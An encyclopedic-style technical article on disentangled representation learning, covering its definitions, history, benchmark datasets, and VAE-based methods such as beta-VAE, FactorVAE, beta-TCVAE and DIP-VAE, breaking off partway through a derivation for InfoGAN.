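# Disentangled representations in variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, and their claimed benefits for robustness, generalisation and interpretability

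## What is a disentangled representation, and what was it expected to do?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts a piece of data, such as an image, before processing it further. A representation is disentangled when each independent way the data vary has its own place in that list. The idea is older than deep learning, but it grew into a research field after 2016, when the methods InfoGAN and beta-VAE learned roughly disentangled representations from unlabelled images.

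### One picture, two codes

A simple example is a collection of small pictures, each showing one white shape on a black background. The pictures differ only in five properties, called factors of variation: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. If a computer drew the pictures and recorded these properties, they are also called ground-truth factors. A 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 pixel values, but the five factors determine all of them.

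One possible code stores those five numbers, each in its own coordinate. Another keeps shape, size and rotation but replaces the positions x and y with u = x + y and v = x − y. The second code loses no information, since x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. But moving the shape to the right changes both u and v, and anyone who needs only the horizontal position has to combine them. Neural networks can learn far worse codes, which mix all five factors nonlinearly.

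The coordinates of such a code are called latent variables, or latents. An encoder network maps a picture to its latents, and a decoder network maps them back to a picture. The first code is disentangled and axis-aligned, meaning that each factor lies along a single latent, while the second is entangled. A good decoder can redraw every picture perfectly from either code, so you can't tell which one a model has learned from the quality of the redrawn pictures.

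### Variational autoencoders and adversarial networks

Two quantities from information theory recur throughout the subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The mutual information of two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions, $I(x;z)=D_{KL}(p(x,z)\,\|\,p(x)p(z))$, and is zero when the variables are independent.

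Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). They assume that a hidden process first draws latents z from a simple prior distribution p(z) and then draws the data x from p(x|z), which the decoder models. Training should make the observed data probable, but computing that probability means summing over every possible z, which is out of reach for a neural decoder. An encoder q(z|x) therefore estimates which latents could have produced a given x, and training maximises a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability:

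$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and its second, the KL term, penalises encoder output that differs from the prior.

In the usual set-up, the prior is a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates, and the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. The latent is then μ + σε, where ε is random noise, which lets training signals pass back through the random step. The KL term is exactly the sum over latents of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture adds nothing to this term, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the picture. Any latent that does carry information increases the KL term, and beta-VAE works by giving that term more weight. Wang, Chen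 and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, suggest that the prior's independent coordinates may be why even plain VAEs sometimes separate factors on simple data. Plain VAEs do this poorly on harder images, such as photographs of celebrities or rendered chairs.

The generative adversarial network (GAN) came from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a year later. A decoder, here called the generator G, turns random noise z into an image. A second network, the discriminator D, outputs the probability that an image came from the real data. The two train against each other:

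$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game between generator and discriminator reaches its optimum exactly when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This result constrains only the distribution of the images, not how the generator uses the coordinates of z. A plain GAN also has no encoder to recover those coordinates from an image, so an adversarial method for disentangling has to add something to the game.

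### From factorial codes to factors of variation

The search for codes with independent parts began in the study of the brain. After Claude Shannon published his theory of information in the late 1940s, the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow both argued that sensory messages are redundant, in that one part often predicts another, and that the nervous system could recode them to take advantage of this. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) gave a reason for wanting independence other than saving space. To judge whether an event is a reliable sign of reward, an animal must know how often the event happens anyway. If the variables in its code are independent, it can work out the probability of any combination from the separate probabilities. With twenty yes-or-no variables, it then needs to learn only twenty numbers, when it could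 otherwise need more than a million. Barlow and his colleagues looked for codes that minimise the summed entropies of the individual bits. For a code that loses no information, this sum is at least the entropy of the whole message, and equals it only when the bits are independent.

A factorial code is a code whose parts are fully independent. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way for neural networks to learn one. Each unit has a predictor, a small network that learns to guess the unit's value from all the other units. The predictors are trained to reduce the squared error of these guesses, while the units are trained to increase it. When no predictor can do better than a constant guess, the units share no information that the predictors can find. Schmidhuber conjectured that this training produces a factorial code whenever a suitable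 one exists, but justified the conjecture only for special cases and tested the method on toy problems. The paper already listed expected benefits, including faster supervised learning and better generalisation.

Predictability minimisation clearly resembles a GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss the resemblance and argue that predictability minimisation is only a side-constraint on a network with some other task. That fits Schmidhuber's paper badly, since the contest was the units' only objective in the experiments he reported there. The real difference is that predictability minimisation uses the contest to make the units of the code independent of each other, whereas a GAN uses it to make the output realistic.

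Statisticians and signal-processing researchers worked on a simpler version of the problem, in which the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, x = Az. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for an unmixing matrix W such that Wx returns the sources, up to their order and scale. This works only if at most one source has a Gaussian distribution. Independent Gaussians of equal spread form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) saw ICA's goal as close to their own but doubted that a linear map could connect real images to their underlying causes.

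In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow revised part of the original idea, concluding that he and Attneave had put too much weight on compression and that the best code depends on what it is for. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has around a billion neurons, so the brain is evidently not compressing its messages into fewer channels.

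Bengio, Courville and Vincent argued for disentangling on the grounds that nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose learner's code will be used for. Computer vision had earlier aimed for invariance, which means learning features that ignore lighting or pose because the task at hand does not need them. But the next task may need them. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio had illustrated this with faces in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012). A program that reads expressions should ignore identity, but one that recognises people depends on it, and in the raw pixels identity can obscure expression. A code that separates the two serves both programs. Bengio, Courville and Vincent therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical. They did not know what training objective would achieve this, and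 left open whether anything beyond fitting the data well was necessary.

Most of the early attempts that followed required knowing the factors beforehand, and the few that did not rarely worked beyond toy data. InfoGAN and beta-VAE were designed to overcome both limitations.

### What counts as disentangled?

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a disentangled representation. The most common is an informal one that Wang and colleagues trace to Bengio, in which a single latent responds to changes in a single factor and is relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Wang and colleagues add that the latents should be statistically independent, a separate requirement that can conflict with the first. In an example they take from work on causal models, a lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, and the positions of both determine where the shadow falls. A code with one latent each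 for lamp, pendulum and shadow fits the informal definition, but its latents cannot be independent because the shadow's position depends on the other two.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, split the informal notion into three properties:

- *Disentanglement*, in their narrower sense, holds when each latent captures at most one factor.
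- *Completeness* holds when a single latent captures each factor.
- *Informativeness* is how accurately one can predict the factors from the code.

A code can have some of these properties without the others. If one latent encodes the sine of the shape's rotation and another encodes the cosine, the code is disentangled, because each latent encodes only rotation, but it is not complete. If one latent encodes both size and horizontal position, the code may be complete for both factors without being disentangled. A code that omits size altogether can still have a single factor in each of its latents. Eastwood and Williams regard a one-to-one match between factors and latents as the ideal, but they concede that a circular factor, such as an angle, does not fit properly into one latent with a standard normal prior. When they trained several models on images of a teapot, even the most complete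 code used three latents for the viewing direction.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement in terms of changes to the world rather than its properties. These changes, or transformations, form a group, so they can be combined and undone. The definition applies when the group is a direct product of subgroups, $G=G_1\times\dots\times G_n$, each of which changes one aspect of the world and leaves the rest alone. Let $f$ map each state of the world $w$ to its code. The code is disentangled with respect to those subgroups if it meets two conditions. First, applying any transformation $g$ to the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code, $f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$. Second, the code must divide into parts so that each subgroup changes only its own part.

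Their example is an object on a grid that wraps round at the edges, so that a step off the right side brings the object back on the left. It can also step through a circle of colours. With N positions in each direction and N colours, one disentangled code is

$$f(x,y,c)=\big(r(x),\,r(y),\,r(c)\big),\qquad r(k)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{N},\;\sin\frac{2\pi k}{N}\right)$$

Each of the three entries is a point on a circle. With N = 4, a step to the right turns the first point by a quarter circle and leaves the other two unchanged. Four steps return it to its start, as they do on the grid. Higgins and colleagues treat this code as a model case, but it would score below the maximum for completeness under Eastwood and Williams's scheme because each point takes two real numbers to write down. When Higgins and colleagues trained a variant of beta-VAE on such a grid, the model encoded each factor in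 one latent along a straight line, so the wrap-around was lost.

Under the symmetry definition, no code can disentangle rotations about three axes from one another. These rotations do not form independent subgroups, because a quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. A code can still keep rotation as a whole apart from colour.

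The definition does not specify which subgroups to use. Horizontal and vertical movement can count as two factors or as a single factor, position, so the same code may satisfy the definition under one choice and fail it under the other. Some groups can even be divided in ways that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division and leave finding it to later work. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) raises the same problem for motion. Velocity can be described by its horizontal and vertical components or by direction and speed, and a model's score depends heavily on which pair the experimenter treats as the true factors. Direction and speed may be the more sensible choice for an animal that steers itself, but the images alone do not determine which pair is correct.

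Researchers are still proposing new definitions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places the condition on the decoder: changing one learned factor must alter the output exactly as changing the corresponding source factors would. This definition also assumes that there are source factors to compare with. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors, and most of the experiments have used such datasets.

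### The standard test images

Five collections of images appear again and again.

| Dataset | What the images show | Factors, with the number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | A flat white shape on black | Shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Car model (183), viewing direction (24), camera elevation (4) | 17,568 |
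| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys, ten per category | Category (5), camera elevation (9), viewing direction (18), lighting (6) | 48,600 |
| Shapes3D | A solid object in a simple room | Floor, wall and object colour (10 each), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | An object on a robot arm, simulated or filmed | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm angles (40 each) | 1,036,800 per version |

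The number of images in each collection is the product of the numbers of values in its row, multiplied by a further ten for SmallNORB to account for the individual toys. Each collection contains every combination once, so the factors are independent when training images are picked at random. Eastwood and Williams also drew the two viewing angles and three colour values for their teapot images independently, then removed some combinations for a later test. In photographs of the world, factors can be correlated. For example, large animals appear on grassland more often than on sofas.

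Even here, the images don't always determine the ground-truth factors. A dSprites square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder could recover its recorded rotation from the pixels.

### The promised benefits

In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio described disentangling the factors as "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data. Proponents also made five promises that were more specific.

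A new task usually depends on only a few factors. Bengio argued that if a representation encodes each factor separately, a learner should need fewer labelled examples to pick out the relevant ones.

Disentangled representations were also expected to help with transfer. Because different tasks share underlying factors, a representation that isolates those factors for one task should help with the next, or in surroundings that are new to the system. Google Research's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) gave self-driving cars and robots as examples.

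Higgins and colleagues expected a model with a disentangled representation to handle new combinations of familiar values, such as a known shape in a colour it had not appeared in during training, by recombining the separate parts of the code.

*Robustness.* Bengio, Courville and Vincent expected separated factors to make a representation significantly more robust to the complicated variation in natural data.

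*Interpretability.* Wang and colleagues reason that if each latent stands for one property that people have a word for, a person can read the code and change one property of a generated image by changing one number.

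## How do beta-VAE and its successors separate factors?

Beta-VAE and the methods that followed it are VAEs with a stronger or more selective penalty on the latents. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made the simplest change, which was to multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a constant β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Setting β = 1 gives the plain VAE. Higgins and colleagues used larger values, from 4 on dSprites to 250 on photographs of celebrities.

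The beta-VAE objective comes from the constrained problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit ε. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a penalty, −β(D_KL − ε), and dropping the constant βε leaves the formula above. A larger β corresponds to a tighter limit. Nobody knows the right limit for a new dataset, so users have to find β by trial and error.

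### What a heavier KL term does

Suppose that encoding an object's position reduces the reconstruction error by 8 nats and adds 3 nats to the KL term, while encoding its rotation reduces the error by 2 nats and adds 1.5. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits. The figures are invented.)

| Factor | Error saved | KL cost | Net gain at β = 1 | Net gain at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
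| Rotation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The model does best by encoding both factors at β = 1, but only position at β = 2. Encoding a factor is worthwhile only while the amount it reduces the error, divided by the KL divergence it adds, exceeds β, so the model would drop position too once β passed 2.67. A real encoder can also add noise to a latent, which stores the factor less precisely instead of dropping it entirely.

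This arithmetic determines how much the model encodes, but not whether each factor gets its own latent. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a tight limit forces the model to find an efficient code, and that a prior with independent coordinates favours independent latents. A separate literature addresses why the latents should line up with the factors instead of with mixtures of them. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this effect with images of a single soft spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, and in places a small change in a latent moved the spot a long way. With β = 150, the model used two latents and the spot moved smoothly as they changed.

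The main numerical test in the original paper used dSprites, a dataset Higgins and colleagues created for the purpose. Their score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor paired images have in common from the differences between their latents. Beta-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for a plain VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN. It also matched DC-IGN, which scored 99.3% but had received information about the factors during training.

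Beta-VAE's 99% score overstates how well it separated the factors. Principal component analysis, a linear method unlikely to recover rotation from pixels, reached 84.9% on the same test. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, later found a beta-VAE that scored 100% even though it did not encode rotation, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. The plain VAE's much lower score still indicates that β makes a difference.

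For images without recorded factors, Higgins and colleagues relied on latent traversals, rows of generated images in which one latent changes and the others stay fixed. On rendered chairs, a plain VAE changed a chair's width and leg style together, while beta-VAE changed them separately.

As the weight β increased, the disentanglement score first rose and then fell. Higgins and colleagues attribute the fall to limited capacity, because a code too small to hold every factor has to compress several into the same latent. Models with more latents needed a larger β. To choose β, they recommend either computing the score on a small labelled subset or looking at traversals. Both methods depend on someone who can recognise the factors, so tuning beta-VAE requires some human knowledge even though training it requires no labels.

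Higgins and colleagues found that a high β also often blurred the reconstructions and erased factors that alter only a few pixels. Most of the later methods in this family were designed to separate the factors without blurring the images.

### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess and colleagues proposed starting with almost no capacity and adding more during training. Their objective replaces the weighted KL term with a penalty for missing a target C:

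$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\gamma\,\big|D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))-C\big|$$

The weight γ was 1,000, large enough to keep the KL term close to C throughout training. On dSprites, C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. At first the latents can carry almost no information. As C rises, the model encodes whatever information improves the reconstruction most, and by the end it has enough capacity for sharp images.

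To reduce pixel error, the model should encode position first, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place has most of its outline wrong. Burgess and colleagues measured the order on dSprites. Below about 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, in equal amounts. It began to encode size at about 6 nats, and then shape and rotation. At 15.4 nats the output had the right shape, and at 23.8 nats it also had the right rotation.

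However, Burgess and colleagues did not use a VAE for that measurement. They gave their model the true factors, and it learned only how strongly to transmit each one and how much noise to add. The result shows which factors are worth encoding first, but it can't show that an encoder working from pixels would put them in separate latents, because the factors were already separate in the model's input.

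The evidence for this is a set of traversals from a VAE trained with the schedule on a coloured version of dSprites. Position, size, shape and rotation changed separately, colour took up three latents, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. Burgess and colleagues gave no disentanglement score for this model. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested the method, which they call AnnealedVAE, in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The dependence between its latents varied much more with the chosen settings than it did for the other methods they tested.

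### What the KL term contains

The KL term concerns one image at a time, whereas disentanglement concerns how the latents vary across the whole dataset. The link between the two is the aggregated posterior, the distribution of latents that results from encoding all N images:

$$q(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(z|x_n)$$

Write $q(z_j)$ for the distribution of latent j alone. Since the prior has independent coordinates, $p(z)=\prod_j p(z_j)$. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and the sum of the log q(z_j) then gives

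$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}$$

Averaging both sides over the images and their latents turns each part into a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big]=\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}}+\underbrace{D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{KL}(q(z_j)\|p(z_j))}_{\text{per-latent mismatch}}$$

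Chen, Li and colleagues published this three-way split in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), building on earlier work by Matthew Hoffman and Matthew Johnson, who had separated out the mutual information. The mutual information measures how much the latents reveal about the image. The total correlation measures how much the latents depend on each other, and is zero when they are independent. The per-latent mismatch measures how far each latent, taken alone, departs from its prior.

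Two latents make this concrete. Let each have a standard normal distribution over the dataset, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the total correlation is

$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)=-\tfrac12\log(0.36)\approx 0.51\text{ nats}$$

Suppose also that the encoder adds noise with variance 0.1 to each latent, so the remaining 0.9 comes from differences between images. The average KL term is then 2.30 nats, of which 0.51 is total correlation, none is mismatch, and 1.79 is information about the image. If the latents were uncorrelated but had the same variances, the KL term would still be 2.30 nats, but all of it would be information. Correlated latents use up part of the KL term by encoding the same thing twice. A tight limit on the KL term therefore favours independent latents, which is consistent with what Higgins and colleagues had hypothesised.

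The split also explains the blur. Beta-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, including the mutual information, so it penalises any information the latents carry about the image. The encoder therefore adds noise, and the latents of similar images begin to overlap. The decoder then receives latents that could have come from any of several images. When training scores the output pixel by pixel, the best output is an average of those images, and averaging one shape in several slightly different places gives it soft edges.

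Kim and Mnih and Chen and colleagues drew the same conclusion, that the extra weight should fall on the total correlation alone. Their objective is

$$\text{ELBO}-\gamma\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The ELBO already contains the total correlation once, so the total correlation's full weight is 1 + γ, while the mutual information and the mismatch keep a weight of 1. Kim and Mnih use this form in FactorVAE. Chen and colleagues write β for the full weight in beta-TCVAE, so the two objectives are identical when β = 1 + γ. The models differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute. For dSprites, q(z) is an average of 737,280 distributions, one per image, so computing its exact value at a single point requires a pass through the whole dataset.

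### FactorVAE: a discriminator on shuffled latents

Although computing q(z) is slow, drawing samples from it is easy: pick an image at random and encode it. FactorVAE needs only samples. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a latent vector for each. These are samples from q(z).
2. Encode a second batch and shuffle the values of each latent separately across the batch, so that a new vector might combine the first latent of one image with the second latent of another. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each latent but destroys any dependence between them, so the results are approximately samples from ∏q(z_j).
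3. Train a discriminator D to output the probability that a vector is unshuffled.
4. Update the encoder and decoder, using the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over unshuffled vectors as the estimate of the total correlation.

The last step works because an ideal discriminator's odds, D/(1 − D), equal the ratio of the two densities, q(z)/∏q(z_j). In the earlier example of two latents with correlation 0.8, an ideal discriminator would output about 0.72 for the vector (1, 1), which is common among the real pairs, and about 0.03 for (1, −1), which arises almost only through shuffling. If the latents were independent, shuffling would not change their joint distribution, so the output would be one half everywhere and the estimate would be zero.

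This is adversarial training as in a GAN, except that the discriminator compares latent vectors instead of images. Kim and Mnih found it much more stable than training on images, because the two distributions of ten-dimensional latent vectors overlap, whereas those of real and generated images may hardly overlap. They also found that batches of 64 were large enough for training.

On dSprites, the best setting of FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 over ten runs on Kim and Mnih's own disentanglement score, while the best setting of beta-VAE averaged about 0.73. Both had a reconstruction error of about 45. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had the lower reconstruction error, 3,515 against 3,570. These comparisons are the right ones for the claim about blur because they cover both separation and image quality. However, neither model reliably separated shape on dSprites,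 and both often mixed shape with size on Shapes3D.

Kim and Mnih also estimated the log-probability that each model assigns to the data, where higher is better. On dSprites, their best beta-VAE scored higher than their best FactorVAE (−46.1 against −51.9). On Shapes3D, FactorVAE scored higher than beta-VAE (−3,520 against −3,534).

FactorVAE's weak point is its discriminator, which Kim and Mnih found consistently underestimated the total correlation. They argued that it still gave a good enough training signal, because the true total correlation fell during training and fell further with a larger γ. Locatello and colleagues, using a different measure on more datasets, found low total correlation in most FactorVAE models but no clear decrease as γ rose.

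Kim and Mnih describe low total correlation as necessary for disentangling independent factors, but not sufficient. If the encoder ignores the image and outputs pure noise, the latents are independent and the total correlation is zero. The same is true if a single latent carries all the information and the rest are noise. Only the reconstruction term in the objective stops the model from adopting such solutions.

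Shape was a problem partly because it has three separate values, which fit poorly into a continuous Gaussian latent. Later work applied the same discriminator to other kinds of latents. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses it on latents that each take one of a fixed number of values. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) uses it in a GAN, on latents that an extra network predicts from the generated images.

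### Beta-TCVAE: an estimate from one batch

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid training another network. An encoder outputs a known distribution for each image, so one can evaluate its density directly. For a batch of M images, let $z^{(i)}$ be the latent vector drawn for image i. The density at that vector is estimated from the encoder's output for every image in the batch:

$$\hat q(z^{(i)})=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k=1}^{M}q(z^{(i)}|x_k)$$

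The mean of $\log\hat q(z^{(i)})$ over the batch then serves as the estimate of the average of log q(z).

The same calculation, applied to each latent separately, estimates the average of log q(z_j). Subtracting the sum of these estimates from the estimate for the whole vector gives the estimated total correlation.

Having image i in every batch matters. Kim and Mnih had tried a more obvious version, drawing latent vectors from the whole dataset and comparing them with a separate batch. But the encoder's distribution for each image narrows during training, so a latent vector whose own image is missing from the batch lies far from every distribution in it, and its estimated density is close to zero. Even with batches of 10,000 images, Kim and Mnih obtained negative estimates of the total correlation, which is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative.

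The factor 1/NM corrects for the batch always including each vector's own image, which a random batch would rarely contain. Because the factor is a constant inside a logarithm, it shifts the estimate but does not change the gradient. Kim and Mnih had also tried keeping the matching images in the batch, and found a trade-off no better than beta-VAE's, though they acknowledge that Chen and colleagues got better results that way.

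The estimate is still biased, putting log q(z) too low on average. Because the total correlation is a difference between such quantities, its error can go in either direction. The bias seems to have done little harm in practice. A second estimator that Chen and colleagues designed to reduce it performed about the same, and smaller batches still worked on a dataset of rendered faces.

Chen and colleagues compared the models by their Mutual Information Gap (MIG), a score that is high when one latent carries far more information about a factor than any other latent does. On dSprites and the rendered faces, beta-TCVAE generally had the highest median score over repeated runs. The best single models on dSprites scored similarly, with 0.53 for beta-TCVAE and 0.50 for beta-VAE, so beta-TCVAE mainly increased how often a run went well. Some beta-TCVAE runs still scored poorly.

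FactorVAE scored lower than beta-VAE on dSprites in this comparison, the opposite of Kim and Mnih's result. The likely reason is that Kim and Mnih used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, whereas Chen and colleagues used fully connected ones and observed that FactorVAE performs poorly with them. The discriminator method is apparently more sensitive to such choices than the batch estimate.

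As β rose, beta-TCVAE kept a better ELBO and a higher MIG than beta-VAE, as one would expect if beta-VAE's extra penalty on mutual information causes the blur. On images of chairs, it also found two subtle properties that beta-VAE had missed, the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. But when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, they saw no significant difference, so the ordinary weight of 1 appears to be harmless.

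Penalising total correlation makes most sense when the true factors are independent. When they aren't, an accurate code has dependent latents, which the penalty discourages. Chen and colleagues tested this with faces that varied only in two viewing angles, showing some combinations up to four times as often as others. Runs that separated the angles well became rarer for every method, though beta-TCVAE still did better than beta-VAE.

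### DIP-VAE: matching the covariance

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced DIP-VAE, short for "disentangled inferred prior". Its goal is to match the aggregated posterior to the prior, which would remove both the total correlation and the per-latent mismatch. Measuring the full difference would again require something like a discriminator, so to reduce computation DIP-VAE matches only the covariance. The covariance of a standard normal prior is the identity matrix, meaning that each latent has variance 1 and each pair has covariance 0.

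The covariance of the latents has two sources. If μ(x) is the mean that the encoder outputs for an image and Σ(x) is the covariance of the noise around it, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[z]=\mathbb{E}_x[\Sigma(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]$$

The encoder adds noise to each latent independently, so any correlation between latents must come from the means. This allows two versions of the penalty. DIP-VAE-I applies it to the covariance of the means, $C=\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]$, and DIP-VAE-II to the covariance of the sampled latents, $C=\mathrm{Cov}[z]$. Both subtract the same expression from the ELBO:

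$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i(C_{ii}-1)^2$$

The two versions of DIP-VAE behave differently when there are more latents than factors. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every latent's mean towards 1, so no latent can go unused. With ten latents and the five factors of dSprites, it may split one factor across several latents. Under DIP-VAE-II, a latent can reach a variance of 1 through noise alone, so the model can leave extra latents unused.

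Estimating the penalty takes one line of arithmetic on each batch, with no discriminator and no comparison of every image with every other. However, covariance detects only linear dependence, so the penalty can miss entangled codes such as the earlier example, u = x + y and v = x − y. If the positions x and y are independent and have the same variance, the covariance of u and v is zero, and after rescaling the code incurs no penalty. But u and v are still dependent, because an extreme value of u is possible only when v is near the middle of its range. For positions spread evenly over a square, their total correlation is about 0.31 nats, which an accurate FactorVAE or beta-TCVAE estimate would detect. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third moments to DIP-VAE-II, but third moments are also zero for this code.

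They tested the models on dSprites and on CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour. Their SAP score is high when one latent predicts a factor much better than the next best latent does. The CelebA scores appear to be percentages, so they are not comparable with those for dSprites.

| Model | SAP, dSprites | Error per pixel, dSprites | SAP, CelebA | Error per pixel, CelebA |
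|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 | 0.35 | 0.088 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.48 | 0.094 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 60 (CelebA: 32) | 0.55 | 0.0113 | 3.72 | 0.157 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.19 | 0.0018 | 3.69 | 0.090 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak penalty | 0.22 | 0.0023 | 2.94 | 0.088 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 0.53 | 0.0079 | 3.93 | 0.148 |

The clearest success is DIP-VAE-I on CelebA, where it almost matched the strongly weighted beta-VAE's disentanglement score with only slightly more reconstruction error than a plain VAE. It scored much lower on dSprites, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the splitting of factors.

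Kumar and colleagues also claim that their objective, unlike beta-VAE's, creates no conflict between disentanglement and fitting the data. Their own figures only partly support this, because the selective penalties reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. DIP-VAE-II needed a strong penalty to score about as well as beta-VAE on dSprites, and its reconstruction error was then more than four times that of the plain VAE. That is still less than the error of the beta-VAE with β = 60, whose output they describe as hazy blobs.

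### Independent samples, dependent means

All these objectives except DIP-VAE-I act on sampled latents, which include the encoder's noise. In later use, though, people normally discard the noise and take the mean μ(x) as the representation. Locatello and colleagues checked whether independence in the samples carries over to the means. For each trained model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the latents and computed its total correlation, once for the samples and once for the means.

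For beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the samples less correlated on every dataset, as intended, but it also made the means substantially more correlated. FactorVAE showed a milder form of the same effect.

Noise can produce this result. If two latents have identical means with a variance of 0.01, and each has independent noise with a variance of 0.99, their samples have a correlation of 0.01 and a total correlation of about 0.00005 nats. A penalty on the samples then has almost no dependence to reduce, even though the two latents are identical without the noise.

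DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means, kept their total correlation low on every dataset. DIP-VAE-II did so on some datasets, such as Shapes3D, but not on dSprites or MPI3D. The DIP-VAE-I result is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the test fits a Gaussian, which captures only covariance, the quantity this method minimises. A code like u and v would therefore have both a low penalty and a low estimated total correlation.

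## How do InfoGAN and other adversarial methods separate factors?

A plain GAN's objective depends only on the distribution of the images it generates, so the generator can ignore one of its random inputs or use one to control several factors. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) added a term that rewards the generator when part of its input can be recovered from the image.

InfoGAN and other adversarial methods split the generator's input into noise z, which supplies unstructured detail, and a code c, which is meant to carry the factors, so an image is x = G(z, c). During training they sample each coordinate of the code independently, so the code is factorial from the start. InfoGAN rewards the information that latents carry about an image, whereas beta-VAE penalises it.

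### A bound on the mutual information

The reward is the mutual information between code and image. Let H(c) be the entropy of the code, which measures how uncertain its value is before anyone sees the image, and let H(c|x) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then

$$I(c;x)=H(c)-H(c|x)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}[\log P(c|x)]$$

The difficulty is P(c|x), the true probability of each code given an image, because computing it would mean running the generator backwards. InfoGAN estimates it with an extra network, Q(c|x). Adding and subtracting log Q gives

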